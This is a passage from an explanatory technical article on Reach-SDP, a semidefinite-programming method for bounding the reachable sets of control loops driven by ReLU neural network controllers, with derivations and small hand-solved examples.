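# Reach-SDP: computing reachable sets of neural network control loops by semidefinite programming

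## Neural network control loops and the question of where they can go

Reach-SDP is a method for working out where a control system can go when a neural network chooses its control inputs. Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania introduced it in a 2020 paper of the same name. Given a set of possible starting states, the method computes a set for each later time step that is guaranteed to contain every state the system could then occupy. An engineer can use these sets to prove, for example, that a drone will reach its target and avoid obstacles from any of the permitted starting states. SDP stands for semidefinite programming, the type of convex optimization the method uses to compute these sets.

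### The loop

A neural feedback loop has two parts. One is the plant, meaning the physical system under control. Its condition at time step $t$ is a vector $x_t$, the state, which for a drone would list positions and velocities. The plant moves according to

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + c,$$

where $u_t$ is the control input, $A$ describes how the state evolves by itself, $B$ how the input pushes it, and $c$ collects outside influences such as gravity. Hu and colleagues let $A$, $B$ and $c$ change from step to step, but the plant has to be linear.

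The other part is the controller, a feedforward network that reads the state and computes an input. Starting from $z^0 = x_t$, each layer multiplies by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector and applies an activation function to every entry:

$$z^{k+1} = \max(0,\; W^k z^k + b^k), \qquad \pi(x_t) = W^{\ell} z^{\ell} + b^{\ell}.$$

The function $\max(0,\cdot)$ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The network is trained before the analysis begins, so its weights and biases are known constants.

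Real actuators have limits, and the network's output may exceed them. The loop therefore clips the output to a permitted range between $\underline{u}$ and $\bar u$:

$$u_t = \min(\max(\pi(x_t), \underline{u}), \bar u).$$

Two extra ReLU layers can clip the controller's output to the limits $\underline{u}$ and $\bar u$, because $\max(v,\underline{u}) = \underline{u} + \max(0, v-\underline{u})$ and $\min(w,\bar u) = \bar u - \max(0, \bar u - w)$. The controller with its limits is therefore still a ReLU network, so clipping requires no new mathematics.

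The plant and controller together form a single map $x_{t+1} = f(x_t)$. It consists of flat pieces joined at kinks, one piece for each pattern of neurons that are "on" (positive) or "off" (zero). A network with 15 neurons has up to $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ such patterns, and running the loop for several steps composes the map with itself, so exact analysis soon requires too much computation.

### Why engineers use networks here, and what testing leaves open

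Many of these networks imitate model predictive control, which solves an optimization problem at every time step to find the best sequence of inputs over several future steps, subject to limits on states and inputs. The controller applies only the first input, then solves the problem again from the new state.

The scheme's weakness is the computation it needs during operation, since the solver must finish within each sampling period. To avoid this, engineers run the predictive controller offline, record pairs of states and inputs, and train a network to reproduce them. The network then needs only a few matrix multiplications to compute each input. Hu and colleagues give reduced online computation as one reason for the interest in neural controllers. But the optimization problem contained the safety limits explicitly, and the network only approximates its solutions, so any guarantee the original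 controller had does not automatically apply to the network.

The obvious response is to simulate the loop from many starting states and see what happens. Suppose the starting states fill the interval from 0 to 1 and an engineer simulates from 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Now add three neurons to the network, contributing

$$\max(0, s+1) - 2\max(0, s) + \max(0, s-1), \qquad s = 100(x - 0.55).$$

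This term is zero except between 0.54 and 0.56, where it peaks at 1. At the first step, all eleven simulations receive the same inputs as before, but a start at 0.55 receives an extra unit of control. A finer grid would catch this spike, but a narrower one could still fall between its points. Samples amount to a proof only when combined with a bound on how fast the control can change between them, and finding that bound is itself a verification problem.

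Training does not rule out spikes. Xiang and Johnson (2018) point out in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems* that even well-trained networks sometimes react in unexpected and incorrect ways to slight changes of input. In a control loop the error can grow, because a wrong control input produces a wrong state, from which the network computes the next control input.

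Statistical learning theory gives bounds on a network's average error on unseen data, but a network with a small average error can still cause a collision from a particular starting state. The bounds also rest on assumptions about the data, typically that training examples are drawn independently from one distribution. Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018) add in *Verisig* that tight bounds of this kind are hard to obtain for deep networks.

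### Reachable sets and the reach-avoid test

Reachability analysis replaces the single trajectory by a set. Let $\mathcal{X}_0$ be the set of all permitted starting states. The reachable set at time $t$ follows from a recursion:

$$\mathcal{R}_0 = \mathcal{X}_0, \qquad \mathcal{R}_{t+1} = f(\mathcal{R}_t).$$

In words, take every state the loop can occupy now, apply one step to each, and collect the results.

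Hu and colleagues use these sets to test a reach-avoid property. The engineer names a goal set $\mathcal{G}$, a number of steps $N$, and for each time step an avoid set $\mathcal{A}_t$, which might be an obstacle or the region beyond a speed limit. The property holds when

$$\mathcal{R}_N \subseteq \mathcal{G} \quad\text{and}\quad \mathcal{R}_t \cap \mathcal{A}_t = \emptyset \ \text{ for } t = 0, \dots, N.$$

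All trajectories must be inside the goal at step $N$, and none may touch an avoid set at any step up to then. The property does not cover what happens after step $N$ or between time steps, which a discrete-time model leaves out.

Computing $\mathcal{R}_t$ exactly is generally intractable, so the engineer instead computes an over-approximation $\bar{\mathcal{R}}_t$, a simpler set such as a polytope or an ellipsoid that contains $\mathcal{R}_t$. Because of this containment, passing the same two checks with the simpler sets proves that the exact sets pass them too. If $\bar{\mathcal{R}}_N$ lies inside the goal, so does $\mathcal{R}_N$, and if $\bar{\mathcal{R}}_t$ misses the avoid set, so does $\mathcal{R}_t$.

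A failed check does not prove that the system can miss the goal. Suppose the goal is the interval from 0 to 0.5, and the over-approximation at the last step runs from 0.1 to 0.6. The true reachable set might run from 0.2 to 0.4, in which case every trajectory reaches the goal and the failed check is a false alarm. It might also run from 0.2 to 0.55, in which case some trajectories miss the goal. The check fails in both cases. Simulation can help here, because a single simulated trajectory that misses the goal proves that not every trajectory reaches it.

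The frequency of false alarms depends on conservatism, the amount by which the over-approximation exceeds the true set. Hu and colleagues therefore aim to find the containing set of smallest volume. They work one time step at a time, computing each set from the previous one. This carries any excess forward but preserves containment, because if $\bar{\mathcal{R}}_t$ contains $\mathcal{R}_t$, then a set that contains $f(\bar{\mathcal{R}}_t)$ also contains $f(\mathcal{R}_t) = \mathcal{R}_{t+1}$.

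### Proving one inequality from another

The remaining task is to prove that a candidate set contains every possible next state. Reach-SDP describes everything in the loop with quadratic inequalities, then uses the S-procedure to show that some of them imply others. The S-procedure comes from robust control, the study of control systems with uncertain components.

A one-variable example has all the ingredients. We know that $1 - x^2 \ge 0$, so $x$ lies between $-1$ and 1. We want the smallest number $b$ for which this implies $x - b \le 0$. The answer is plainly 1, but the point is to find it by a calculation that also works with hundreds of variables. Multiply the known inequality by a weight $\lambda \ge 0$, add the expression we want to bound, and require the sum to be nonpositive for every real $x$:

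$$\lambda(1 - x^2) + (x - b) \le 0.$$

Wherever $1 - x^2 \ge 0$, the first term is nonnegative, so the second must be nonpositive, which is the implication we wanted. The weight $\lambda$ is a multiplier.

The condition "for every real $x$" looks like infinitely many conditions, but it is equivalent to a single one on a matrix. The left-hand side equals

$$\begin{bmatrix} x \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}^{\top} \begin{bmatrix} -\lambda & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & \lambda - b \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} x \\ 1 \end{bmatrix},$$

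and it is nonpositive for all $x$ exactly when the matrix in the middle is negative semidefinite, meaning that $v^\top M v \le 0$ for every vector $v$. The entries of this matrix depend linearly on the unknowns $\lambda$ and $b$. A requirement of this form is a linear matrix inequality, or LMI. Minimizing a linear objective, here $b$, subject to an LMI is a semidefinite program. Such problems are convex, so a solver cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

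Negative semidefiniteness requires $\lambda \ge 0$, $b \ge \lambda$ and $\lambda(b - \lambda) \ge \tfrac14$, hence $b \ge \lambda + \tfrac{1}{4\lambda}$. Setting $\lambda = 1$ proves $x \le 1.25$, which is true but loose. The best choice, $\lambda = \tfrac12$, proves $x \le 1$. The sum is then $-\tfrac12(x-1)^2$, which is never positive. Any admissible multiplier gives a valid bound, and the optimizer searches for the multiplier that gives the tightest one.

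In Reach-SDP, inequalities describing the current set and the behaviour of the neurons replace $1 - x^2 \ge 0$, and a boundary of the next set replaces $x \le b$. Each known inequality has its own multiplier. If there is only one known inequality and some point satisfies it strictly, the S-procedure finds a multiplier whenever the implication is true. With several known inequalities, the implication can be true even when no suitable multipliers exist, so the resulting bound is valid but may be conservative.

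### Where the method came from

This use of quadratic constraints on neural networks goes back to *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints* (2019) by Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, who also co-wrote Reach-SDP. Their method, now known as DeepSDP, applies to a network alone and tests whether all its outputs for a given set of inputs fall within a safe region. It replaces the activation functions with quadratic inequalities that they satisfy, such as those expressing bounded slope, so anything provable from the inequalities also holds for the real network. *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* (2025) derives the same program as the dual of a search for an extreme output under quadratic constraints. The small example above can also be read as a dual, since its $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier of the problem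 "maximize $x$ subject to $x^2 \le 1$".

DeepSDP analyzed a network without a plant, though Fazlyab and colleagues mentioned feedback control as one use of such networks and closed-loop stability as a possible extension. Meanwhile, other groups had studied the closed loop with different methods. Ivanov and colleagues used the fact that the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped activation function, solves a quadratic differential equation. Their tool Verisig rewrites the network as a hybrid system, a model that combines continuous motion with jumps between discrete modes, and joins it to a hybrid model of the plant. Existing reachability software then analyzes the combined model. The plant can be nonlinear, and they verified a quadrotor whose network imitated a model predictive controller. The translation requires sigmoid-type activations, so it does not work for ReLU networks.

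Two methods from 2019 replaced the network with polynomials. Hu and colleagues report that ReachNN, which uses Bernstein polynomials, accepts any activation function whose rate of change is bounded. Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan fitted piecewise polynomials to a ReLU controller and bounded the error of the fit. Sherlock, an earlier tool by Dutta and colleagues, instead uses mixed-integer linear programming to compute the output range of a ReLU network on its own, without the rest of the control loop.

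Xiang and Johnson used a simpler method in 2018. They divided the set of network inputs into rectangular cells and, for each cell, worked through the network layer by layer. For each neuron, they solved two linear programs to find the smallest and largest inputs to its activation function. Because common activation functions never decrease, those two values also determine the range of the neuron's output. They then used the resulting range of control inputs in a standard reachability computation for the plant, alternating between the two computations from one time step to the next.

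Reach-SDP extended DeepSDP to closed loops by adding the plant equation and the input limits to the semidefinite program. Hu and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, theirs was the first method based on convex optimization for reachability analysis of closed loops with neural networks. The preprint repeats this claim in its conclusion, while the conference version of December 2020 keeps it in the introduction but calls the method "novel" in the conclusion. Taken literally, the claim is too broad, because Xiang and Johnson had used linear programs, which are convex, on closed loops two years earlier. Neither version cites their paper.

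Xiang and Johnson's linear programs bound one neuron at a time over a box, which amounts to interval arithmetic and discards the relations between neurons and between the state and the input it produces. Reach-SDP keeps the current state, all the neurons and the next state in one program, so it can use those relations to tighten the bound. However, its matrix inequality grows with the network, and Everett, Habibi and How later returned to linear programs with their faster method, Reach-LP.

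## The one-step program, derived and solved by hand

Reach-SDP solves a semidefinite program for each time step. Given a set that contains the current state $x$, the program computes a set that contains every possible next state $x^+ = Ax + Bu + c$. The first task is to write quadratic inequalities expressing that the current state lies in the given set and that every neuron computes a ReLU.

### The current set

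Suppose the current set is a polytope, meaning all states that satisfy $m$ linear inequalities $H_i x \le h_i$. Each inequality has a slack $h_i - H_i x$, which is zero on the corresponding facet and positive further inside. The product of two nonnegative slacks is nonnegative, and so is any sum of such products with nonnegative weights $\Gamma_{ij}$:

$$\sum_{i,j} \Gamma_{ij}\,(h_i - H_i x)(h_j - H_j x) \ge 0.$$

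The weights form a symmetric matrix $\Gamma$ of multipliers, and every entry of it must be nonnegative. The slacks together form the vector $h - Hx$, which is the matrix $F = [\,-H \;\; h\,]$ times the column $(x, 1)$. The sum is therefore $(x, 1)^\top P\,(x, 1)$ with

$$P = F^\top \Gamma F.$$ For the interval from $-1$ to 1 the slacks are $1-x$ and $1+x$. Their product is $1 - x^2$, the inequality from the one-variable example.

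Constraining the products of slacks still excludes every point outside a bounded polytope, even though two negative slacks also have a positive product. The facets enclose the polytope from all sides, so a point that violates one inequality always satisfies another strictly. The product of those two slacks is negative, which excludes the point.

The diagonal weights $\Gamma_{ii}$ are useless because each multiplies a square, which is nonnegative both inside and outside the set. Fazlyab and colleagues set them to zero. Hu and colleagues leave them in, which is harmless because the optimizer can set them to zero. Without them, there is one multiplier per pair of facets, or 28 for an octagon. For boxes, Fazlyab and colleagues use a shorter description that multiplies only opposite faces, so it needs one multiplier per coordinate. It omits products such as $(1-x_1)(1-x_2)$, which relate different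 coordinates and would give the optimizer more multipliers to choose.

An ellipsoid is simpler. It consists of the states with $\|Dx + d\|_2 \le 1$ for some symmetric matrix $D$ and vector $d$. This is already a single quadratic inequality, so one multiplier $\mu \ge 0$ is enough:

$$P = \mu \begin{bmatrix} -D^\top D & -D^\top d \\ -d^\top D & 1 - d^\top d \end{bmatrix}.$$

Hu and colleagues call this matrix $A$, a letter they also use for the plant, and $D$ avoids the clash.

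### The neurons

Let $v_i$ be the number that enters neuron $i$ and $y_i = \max(0, v_i)$ the number that leaves it. Three facts describe the neuron:

$$y_i \ge v_i, \qquad y_i \ge 0, \qquad y_i^2 = v_i y_i.$$

The equation means that $y_i(y_i - v_i) = 0$, so the output is either zero or equal to the input. The two inequalities require it to be the larger of these, so the ReLU is the only function that satisfies all three constraints. The inequalities have multipliers $\nu_i \ge 0$ and $\eta_i \ge 0$. The equation's multiplier $\lambda_i$ can have either sign, because the expression it multiplies is always zero.

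A fourth fact compares two neurons. A straight line through any two points on the graph of the ReLU has a slope $s$ between 0 and 1, so $s^2 \le s$. Substituting $s = (y_j - y_i)/(v_j - v_i)$ and multiplying by $(v_j - v_i)^2$ gives

$$(y_j - y_i)^2 \le (y_j - y_i)(v_j - v_i).$$

When the two inputs are equal, so are the outputs, and both sides are zero. This is the coupling inequality, and its weight $\lambda_{ij} \ge 0$ is a coupling multiplier. The two neurons can be in different layers, as long as they share an activation function. Fazlyab and colleagues expect these inequalities to reduce conservatism considerably, especially in deep networks. With $n$ neurons there are $n(n-1)/2$ such inequalities.

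The coupling inequalities follow logically from the first three facts, which already determine every output. Adding them by hand still helps, because the S-procedure can miss true consequences when it starts from several inequalities.

All four kinds of fact fit into one expression. Write $v$ and $y$ for the vectors of all inputs and outputs. Then

$$2\sum_i \left[\lambda_i (v_i y_i - y_i^2) + \nu_i (y_i - v_i) + \eta_i y_i\right] + 2\sum_{i<j} \lambda_{ij}\left[(y_j - y_i)(v_j - v_i) - (y_j - y_i)^2\right] \ge 0,$$

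and the left-hand side equals

$$\begin{bmatrix} v \\ y \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}^{\top} Q \begin{bmatrix} v \\ y \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad Q = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & T & -\nu \\ T & -2T & \rho \\ -\nu^\top & \rho^\top & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \rho = \nu + \eta.$$

The symmetric matrix $T$ holds the remaining multipliers. Its off-diagonal entry for neurons $i$ and $j$ is $-\lambda_{ij}$, and its diagonal entry for neuron $i$ is $\lambda_i$ plus the coupling multipliers of all pairs that include neuron $i$.

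The preprint of the Reach-SDP paper uses the matrix form above, but the conference version has $\mathrm{diag}(\lambda) + T$ in place of $T$. Its $T$ already contains the $\lambda_i$, so each $\lambda_i$ is counted twice. This doubling does not change what the program can prove, because each $\lambda_i$ is a free number. Both versions also list $T$ as positive semidefinite, a restriction the derivation does not need.

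The sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent also have slopes between 0 and 1, so the coupling inequality applies to them unchanged. But they don't satisfy an exact quadratic equation like $y^2 = vy$, so Fazlyab and colleagues enclose the curve between pairs of straight lines, and they get a closer fit by combining several pairs.

### One vector for the whole loop

In the conference version, the two extra ReLU layers that clip the control input take the form

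$$z^{\ell+1} = \max(0,\; W^\ell z^\ell + b^\ell - \underline{u}), \qquad z^{\ell+2} = \max(0,\; \bar u - \underline{u} - z^{\ell+1}), \qquad u = \bar u - z^{\ell+2}.$$

Suppose the limits are $-1$ and 1. If the network's raw output is 1.7, the first extra layer produces 2.7, the second produces 0, and the plant receives $u = 1$. If the raw output is 0.4, the two layers produce 1.4 and 0.6, and the plant receives $u = 0.4$. The matrix $Q$ also covers these two layers and their coupling with neurons inside the network.

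The inequalities so far involve different variables. The current set concerns $x$, the ReLU facts concern $v$ and $y$, and the bound to be proved concerns $x^+$. To add them up, Hu and colleagues write them all in terms of one stacked vector that holds the state and every activation:

$$\xi = (x,\; z^1,\; \dots,\; z^{\ell+2}).$$

The stacked vector's length is the number of states, plus the number of hidden neurons, plus twice the number of control inputs. For a loop with two states, 15 hidden neurons and one input, that is 19 entries. Appending a 1 for the constant terms makes 20, so the program uses a $20 \times 20$ matrix.

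Everything else in the loop is an affine function of $\xi$, meaning a linear function plus a constant. A neuron's input is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a bias, and the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the last layer's outputs plus a constant. A change-of-basis matrix records each of these relations:

$$E_{\text{in}} \begin{bmatrix} \xi \\ 1 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} x \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad E_{\text{mid}} \begin{bmatrix} \xi \\ 1 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} v \\ y \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad E_{\text{out}} \begin{bmatrix} \xi \\ 1 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} x^+ \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

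The first matrix picks out the state. The third contains the plant, with $u = \bar u - z^{\ell+2}$ substituted:

$$E_{\text{in}} = \begin{bmatrix} I & 0 & \cdots & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & \cdots & 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad E_{\text{out}} = \begin{bmatrix} A & 0 & \cdots & 0 & -B & B\bar u + c \\ 0 & 0 & \cdots & 0 & 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The middle matrix contains the network. For a single hidden layer, so that $\xi = (x, z^1, z^2, z^3)$, it is

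$$E_{\text{mid}} = \begin{bmatrix} W^0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & b^0 \\ 0 & W^1 & 0 & 0 & b^1 - \underline{u} \\ 0 & 0 & -I & 0 & \bar u - \underline{u} \\ 0 & I & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & I & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The top three rows compute the inputs to the hidden layer and the two clipping layers, and the next three copy those layers' outputs. Each additional hidden layer adds one row to each group.

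With these matrices, a quadratic expression in any of the three sets of variables becomes a quadratic expression in $\xi$. For the current set,

$$\begin{bmatrix} x \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}^\top P \begin{bmatrix} x \\ 1 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} \xi \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}^\top E_{\text{in}}^\top P E_{\text{in}} \begin{bmatrix} \xi \\ 1 \end{bmatrix},$$

and the other two work the same way. The products that result are $M_{\text{in}} = E_{\text{in}}^\top P E_{\text{in}}$, $M_{\text{mid}} = E_{\text{mid}}^\top Q E_{\text{mid}}$ and $M_{\text{out}} = E_{\text{out}}^\top S E_{\text{out}}$. The matrix $S$ describes the next set, or one side of it, as the points where

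$$\begin{bmatrix} x^+ \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}^\top S \begin{bmatrix} x^+ \\ 1 \end{bmatrix} \le 0.$$

### The matrix condition and its proof

The central theorem of Reach-SDP concerns the sum of these three matrices. If there are multipliers for which

$$M_{\text{in}} + M_{\text{mid}} + M_{\text{out}} \preceq 0,$$

where $\preceq 0$ means negative semidefinite, then every possible next state satisfies the inequality that $S$ describes.

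To prove this, we take any state in the current set, run the loop for one step, and write the state and all the activations into $\xi$. Multiplying the matrix condition by $(\xi, 1)$ from both sides gives a sum of three numbers that is at most zero. The first is nonnegative because the state lies in the current set, and the second because the activations are actual ReLU outputs. The third, which by the definition of $E_{\text{out}}$ is the value of the inequality at the next state, must therefore be at most zero.

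In the second step, the middle expression is nonnegative only when the entries of $\xi$ are activations that the network actually produces. Hu and colleagues claim in the preprint that it is nonnegative for every vector $\xi$, but the proof needs only the vectors the network produces, so the theorem stands. The matrix condition has to hold for every real vector, including those that no run of the loop could produce, so it is sufficient but not necessary.

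### Polytopes and ellipsoids as output

The engineer chooses the shape of the next set. For a polytope, the engineer fixes the facet directions $a_1, \dots, a_m$ in advance and looks for the smallest $b_i$ with $a_i^\top x^+ \le b_i$ in each direction. The corresponding matrix is

$$S_i = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & a_i \\ a_i^\top & -2b_i \end{bmatrix},$$

which is linear in $b_i$. The network weights and the plant are known numbers inside the change-of-basis matrices, and the multipliers enter $P$ and $Q$ linearly. The whole condition is therefore a linear matrix inequality, and minimizing $b_i$ subject to it is a semidefinite program. There is one such program for each facet direction, and each has its own multipliers. Every resulting half-space contains all the next states, so their intersection does too.

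Hu and colleagues fix the directions because searching for the polytope of smallest volume is hard. Each program then finds the tightest half-space that can be proved, using the multipliers, to contain the reachable set. Hu and colleagues call this the tightest half-space containing the set, but it may be looser. A mixed-integer linear program, the approach behind Sherlock, could compute the exact $b_i$. Hu and colleagues object that this approach scales poorly with the size of the network and with the dimension and volume of the starting set, and that it produces only polytopes.

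Good facet directions are also hard to find when the state has many dimensions, and Hu and colleagues recommend ellipsoids for such plants. The next set is then $\|Dx^+ + d\|_2 \le 1$, where $D$ and $d$ are unknowns. Its center is $-D^{-1}d$, and its volume is proportional to $1/\det D$. Minimizing the volume therefore means minimizing $-\log\det D$, which is convex for positive definite $D$. A single program determines the ellipsoid's position, orientation and size.

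There is one obstacle. The matrix for an ellipsoid,

$$S = \begin{bmatrix} D^2 & Dd \\ d^\top D & d^\top d - 1 \end{bmatrix},$$

contains products of unknowns, so the condition is no longer linear in them. The Schur complement, a standard identity for matrices divided into blocks, removes the products. Let $G = [\,D \;\; d\,]\,E_{\text{out}}$, which is linear in $D$ and $d$, and let $e$ be the vector that is zero except for a 1 in its last position. Then $M_{\text{out}} = G^\top G - ee^\top$, and

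$$M_{\text{in}} + M_{\text{mid}} - ee^\top + G^\top G \preceq 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \begin{bmatrix} M_{\text{in}} + M_{\text{mid}} - ee^\top & G^\top \\ G & -I \end{bmatrix} \preceq 0.$$

The matrix on the right is larger, but all its entries are linear in the unknowns, so a solver can handle it.

For this step, Hu and colleagues cite *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming* (Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2019), which covers networks without a plant. It assumes that the network's input is random and lies in a known ellipsoid with probability at least $p$. Every input in that ellipsoid produces an output in the computed output ellipsoid, so the output lies there with probability at least $p$. Likewise, in a control loop, if the starting state lies in the initial ellipsoid with 95 percent probability, the whole trajectory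 stays in the computed sets with at least 95 percent probability.

The required size of the initial ellipsoid depends on what the engineer knows about the starting state. For a two-dimensional Gaussian state, a 95 percent ellipsoid extends about 2.4 standard deviations from the mean. If only the mean and covariance are known, Fazlyab and colleagues use Chebyshev's inequality, which gives $\sqrt{2/0.05}$, or about 6.3 standard deviations. This ellipsoid is wider because the bound must hold for any distribution with that mean and covariance.

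### A loop with two identical neurons

An invented loop, small enough to solve by hand, illustrates the program and the effect of the coupling multipliers. The plant has one state, the controller has two ReLU neurons, and there are no input limits:

$$x^+ = 0.25x + u, \qquad u = \max(0, x) - \max(0, x), \qquad x \in [-1, 1].$$

The two neurons cancel, so the control input is always zero and the exact next set is $[-0.25, 0.25]$. The program, however, treats $y_1$ and $y_2$ as separate unknowns. For the upper end of the interval, it searches for the smallest $b$ with $0.25x + y_1 - y_2 \le b$. It can use $1 - x^2 \ge 0$, with a multiplier $\gamma$, and the ReLU facts for each neuron, with $v_1 = v_2 = x$.

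**Without coupling multipliers.** Set $\gamma = \tfrac14$, $\lambda_1 = 1$, $\nu_2 = \tfrac34$ and $\eta_2 = \tfrac14$, and all other multipliers to zero. The weighted sum is

$$(0.25x + y_1 - y_2 - b) + \tfrac14(1 - x^2) + (x y_1 - y_1^2) + \tfrac34(y_2 - x) + \tfrac14 y_2 = -\left(y_1 - \tfrac{x}{2} - \tfrac12\right)^2 + \tfrac12 - b.$$

It is nonpositive for all $x$, $y_1$ and $y_2$ when $b \ge \tfrac12$, which proves $x^+ \le 0.5$. The same calculation in matrix form, with $b = \tfrac12$ and the variables in the order $(x, y_1, y_2, 1)$, is

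$$\underbrace{\begin{bmatrix} -\tfrac12 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & \tfrac12 \end{bmatrix}}_{M_{\text{in}}} + \underbrace{\begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 & -\tfrac34 \\ 1 & -2 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 \\ -\tfrac34 & 0 & 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}}_{M_{\text{mid}}} + \underbrace{\begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 & \tfrac14 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & -1 \\ \tfrac14 & 1 & -1 & -1 \end{bmatrix}}_{M_{\text{out}}} = -2\,r r^\top,$$

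with $r = (-\tfrac12, 1, 0, -\tfrac12)$. A matrix of the form $-2rr^\top$ is always negative semidefinite. (The matrices represent twice the weighted sum, because of the factor 2 in the definitions of $Q$ and $S_i$.)

No other choice of these multipliers gives a smaller bound. The proof averages over two points $(x, y_1, y_2)$, namely $(1, 1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0, 0)$. The first point is impossible for a ReLU because the second neuron has input 1 and output 0, which violates $y_2 \ge x$. But $y_2 - x$ is $-1$ at the first point and $1$ at the second, so its average is zero and the inequality holds on average. Every other known fact also holds on average, so together the facts contribute a nonnegative amount to the average of the weighted sum. The weighted sum must be nonpositive at both points, so its average is also nonpositive. Therefore the average of $0.25x + y_1 - y_2 - b$ cannot be positive.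 Since the average of $0.25x + y_1 - y_2$ is $\tfrac12$, $b$ must be at least $\tfrac12$.

The result also has a geometric explanation. For inputs between $-1$ and 1, the weighted sums can at best confine each neuron to the triangle between the graph of the ReLU and the line segment joining the graph's endpoints, $(-1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$. At $x = 0$, an output can then be anything from 0 to $\tfrac12$. Since no constraint links the two neurons, one can output $\tfrac12$ while the other outputs 0, and the control input appears to reach $\tfrac12$.

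The lower end of the interval follows by symmetry. Replacing $x$ by $-x$ and each $y_i$ by $y_i - x$, then swapping the neurons, turns the problem for the upper end into the problem for the lower end. Without coupling multipliers, the program therefore returns $[-0.5, 0.5]$, which is twice as wide as the exact set.

**With coupling multipliers.** Both neurons receive the same input, so $v_2 - v_1 = 0$ and the coupling inequality becomes $(y_2 - y_1)^2 \le 0$. This forces the two neurons to agree. In the weighted sum it appears as a new term, $-\lambda_{12}(y_1 - y_2)^2$. Using only this term and $\gamma = \tfrac18$ gives

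$$(0.25x + y_1 - y_2 - b) + \tfrac18(1 - x^2) - \lambda_{12}(y_1 - y_2)^2 \;\le\; \tfrac14 + \frac{1}{4\lambda_{12}} - b,$$

so the bound is 0.275 for $\lambda_{12} = 10$ and 0.2525 for $\lambda_{12} = 100$. It approaches the exact value of 0.25 as the coupling multiplier grows.

The program can also reach 0.25 exactly with small multipliers by combining the coupling inequality with the facts about single neurons. Take $\gamma = \tfrac18$, $\lambda_1 = 1$, $\lambda_2 = -\tfrac12$, $\nu_2 = \tfrac12$ and $\lambda_{12} = 1$. With $b = \tfrac14$, the sum is a single negative square:

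$$(0.25x + y_1 - y_2 - \tfrac14) + \tfrac18(1 - x^2) + (xy_1 - y_1^2) - \tfrac12(xy_2 - y_2^2) + \tfrac12(y_2 - x) - (y_1 - y_2)^2$$
$$= -2\left(y_1 - \tfrac12 y_2 - \tfrac14 x - \tfrac14\right)^2.$$

The multiplier $\lambda_2$ is negative, which is allowed because it multiplies an equality constraint. No smaller upper bound is possible, since the state $x = 1$ leads to $x^+ = 0.25$. By the same symmetry as before, the lower bound is $-0.25$, so the program returns the exact reachable set.

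The effect does not require identical neurons, which are rare in trained networks. For any two neurons, the coupling inequality implies $|y_j - y_i| \le |v_j - v_i|$, so if their inputs differ by at most 0.1, their outputs do too. The inequality is most useful when the neurons have similar inputs and large weights of opposite sign, since a small difference between their outputs would otherwise produce a large control input.

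### Where the excess in one step comes from

The plant equation adds no conservatism to a polytope's facets. Without the network, the program would return the exact $b_i$ for any bounded polytope with an interior, because the duality theorem of linear programming guarantees that suitable multipliers exist. Any looseness in a given direction therefore comes from replacing the neurons' exact behavior with weighted sums of inequalities.

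Coupling multipliers do not always remove it. Consider a second invented loop with only one neuron, $x^+ = \max(0, x) - 0.75x$, starting from $[-1, 3]$. The exact next set is $[0, 0.75]$. The slacks are now $x + 1$ and $3 - x$, and the best multipliers are $\tfrac18$ for their product and $\lambda_1 = \tfrac12$. With these the weighted sum is

$$(y - 0.75x - b) + \tfrac18(x+1)(3-x) + \tfrac12(xy - y^2) = -\tfrac12\left(y - \tfrac{x}{2} - 1\right)^2 + \tfrac78 - b,$$

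which proves only $x^+ \le 0.875$. There is no second neuron to compare with, so coupling cannot help. Hu and colleagues mention that bounds on each neuron's input, valid for the current set, can tighten the description of the ReLUs.

The choice of output shape is the other source of excess, and would remain one even if the program described every neuron perfectly. Suppose the exact next set is the square $[-1, 1] \times [-1, 1]$, with area 4. Four facet directions reproduce it exactly, while the smallest ellipse around it is a circle of area $2\pi$, about 57 percent more. If the next states instead lie on the diagonal from $(-1, -1)$ to $(1, 1)$, the same four facet directions still give the full square, although the diagonal has no area. Adding the two directions perpendicular to the diagonal makes the polytope exact.

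Polytopes and ellipsoids are convex, but a ReLU controller can produce a reachable set that isn't, and then no choice of facets fits it exactly. Suppose the first state stays the same and the controller sets the second to $\max(0, x_1) + \max(0, -x_1)$, which is $|x_1|$. Starting states with $x_1$ between $-1$ and 1 then end up on a V-shaped curve, and the smallest convex set containing that curve is a filled triangle. To get a tighter enclosure, an engineer has to split the initial set and enclose each arm of the V separately.

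## The double integrator: six steps with polytopes

The one-step program takes a polytope and returns a polytope, so its output can serve as its next input. Hu and colleagues compute the whole sequence of sets this way:

$$\bar{\mathcal{R}}_0 = \mathcal{X}_0, \qquad \bar{\mathcal{R}}_{t+1} = \text{Reach-SDP}(\bar{\mathcal{R}}_t).$$

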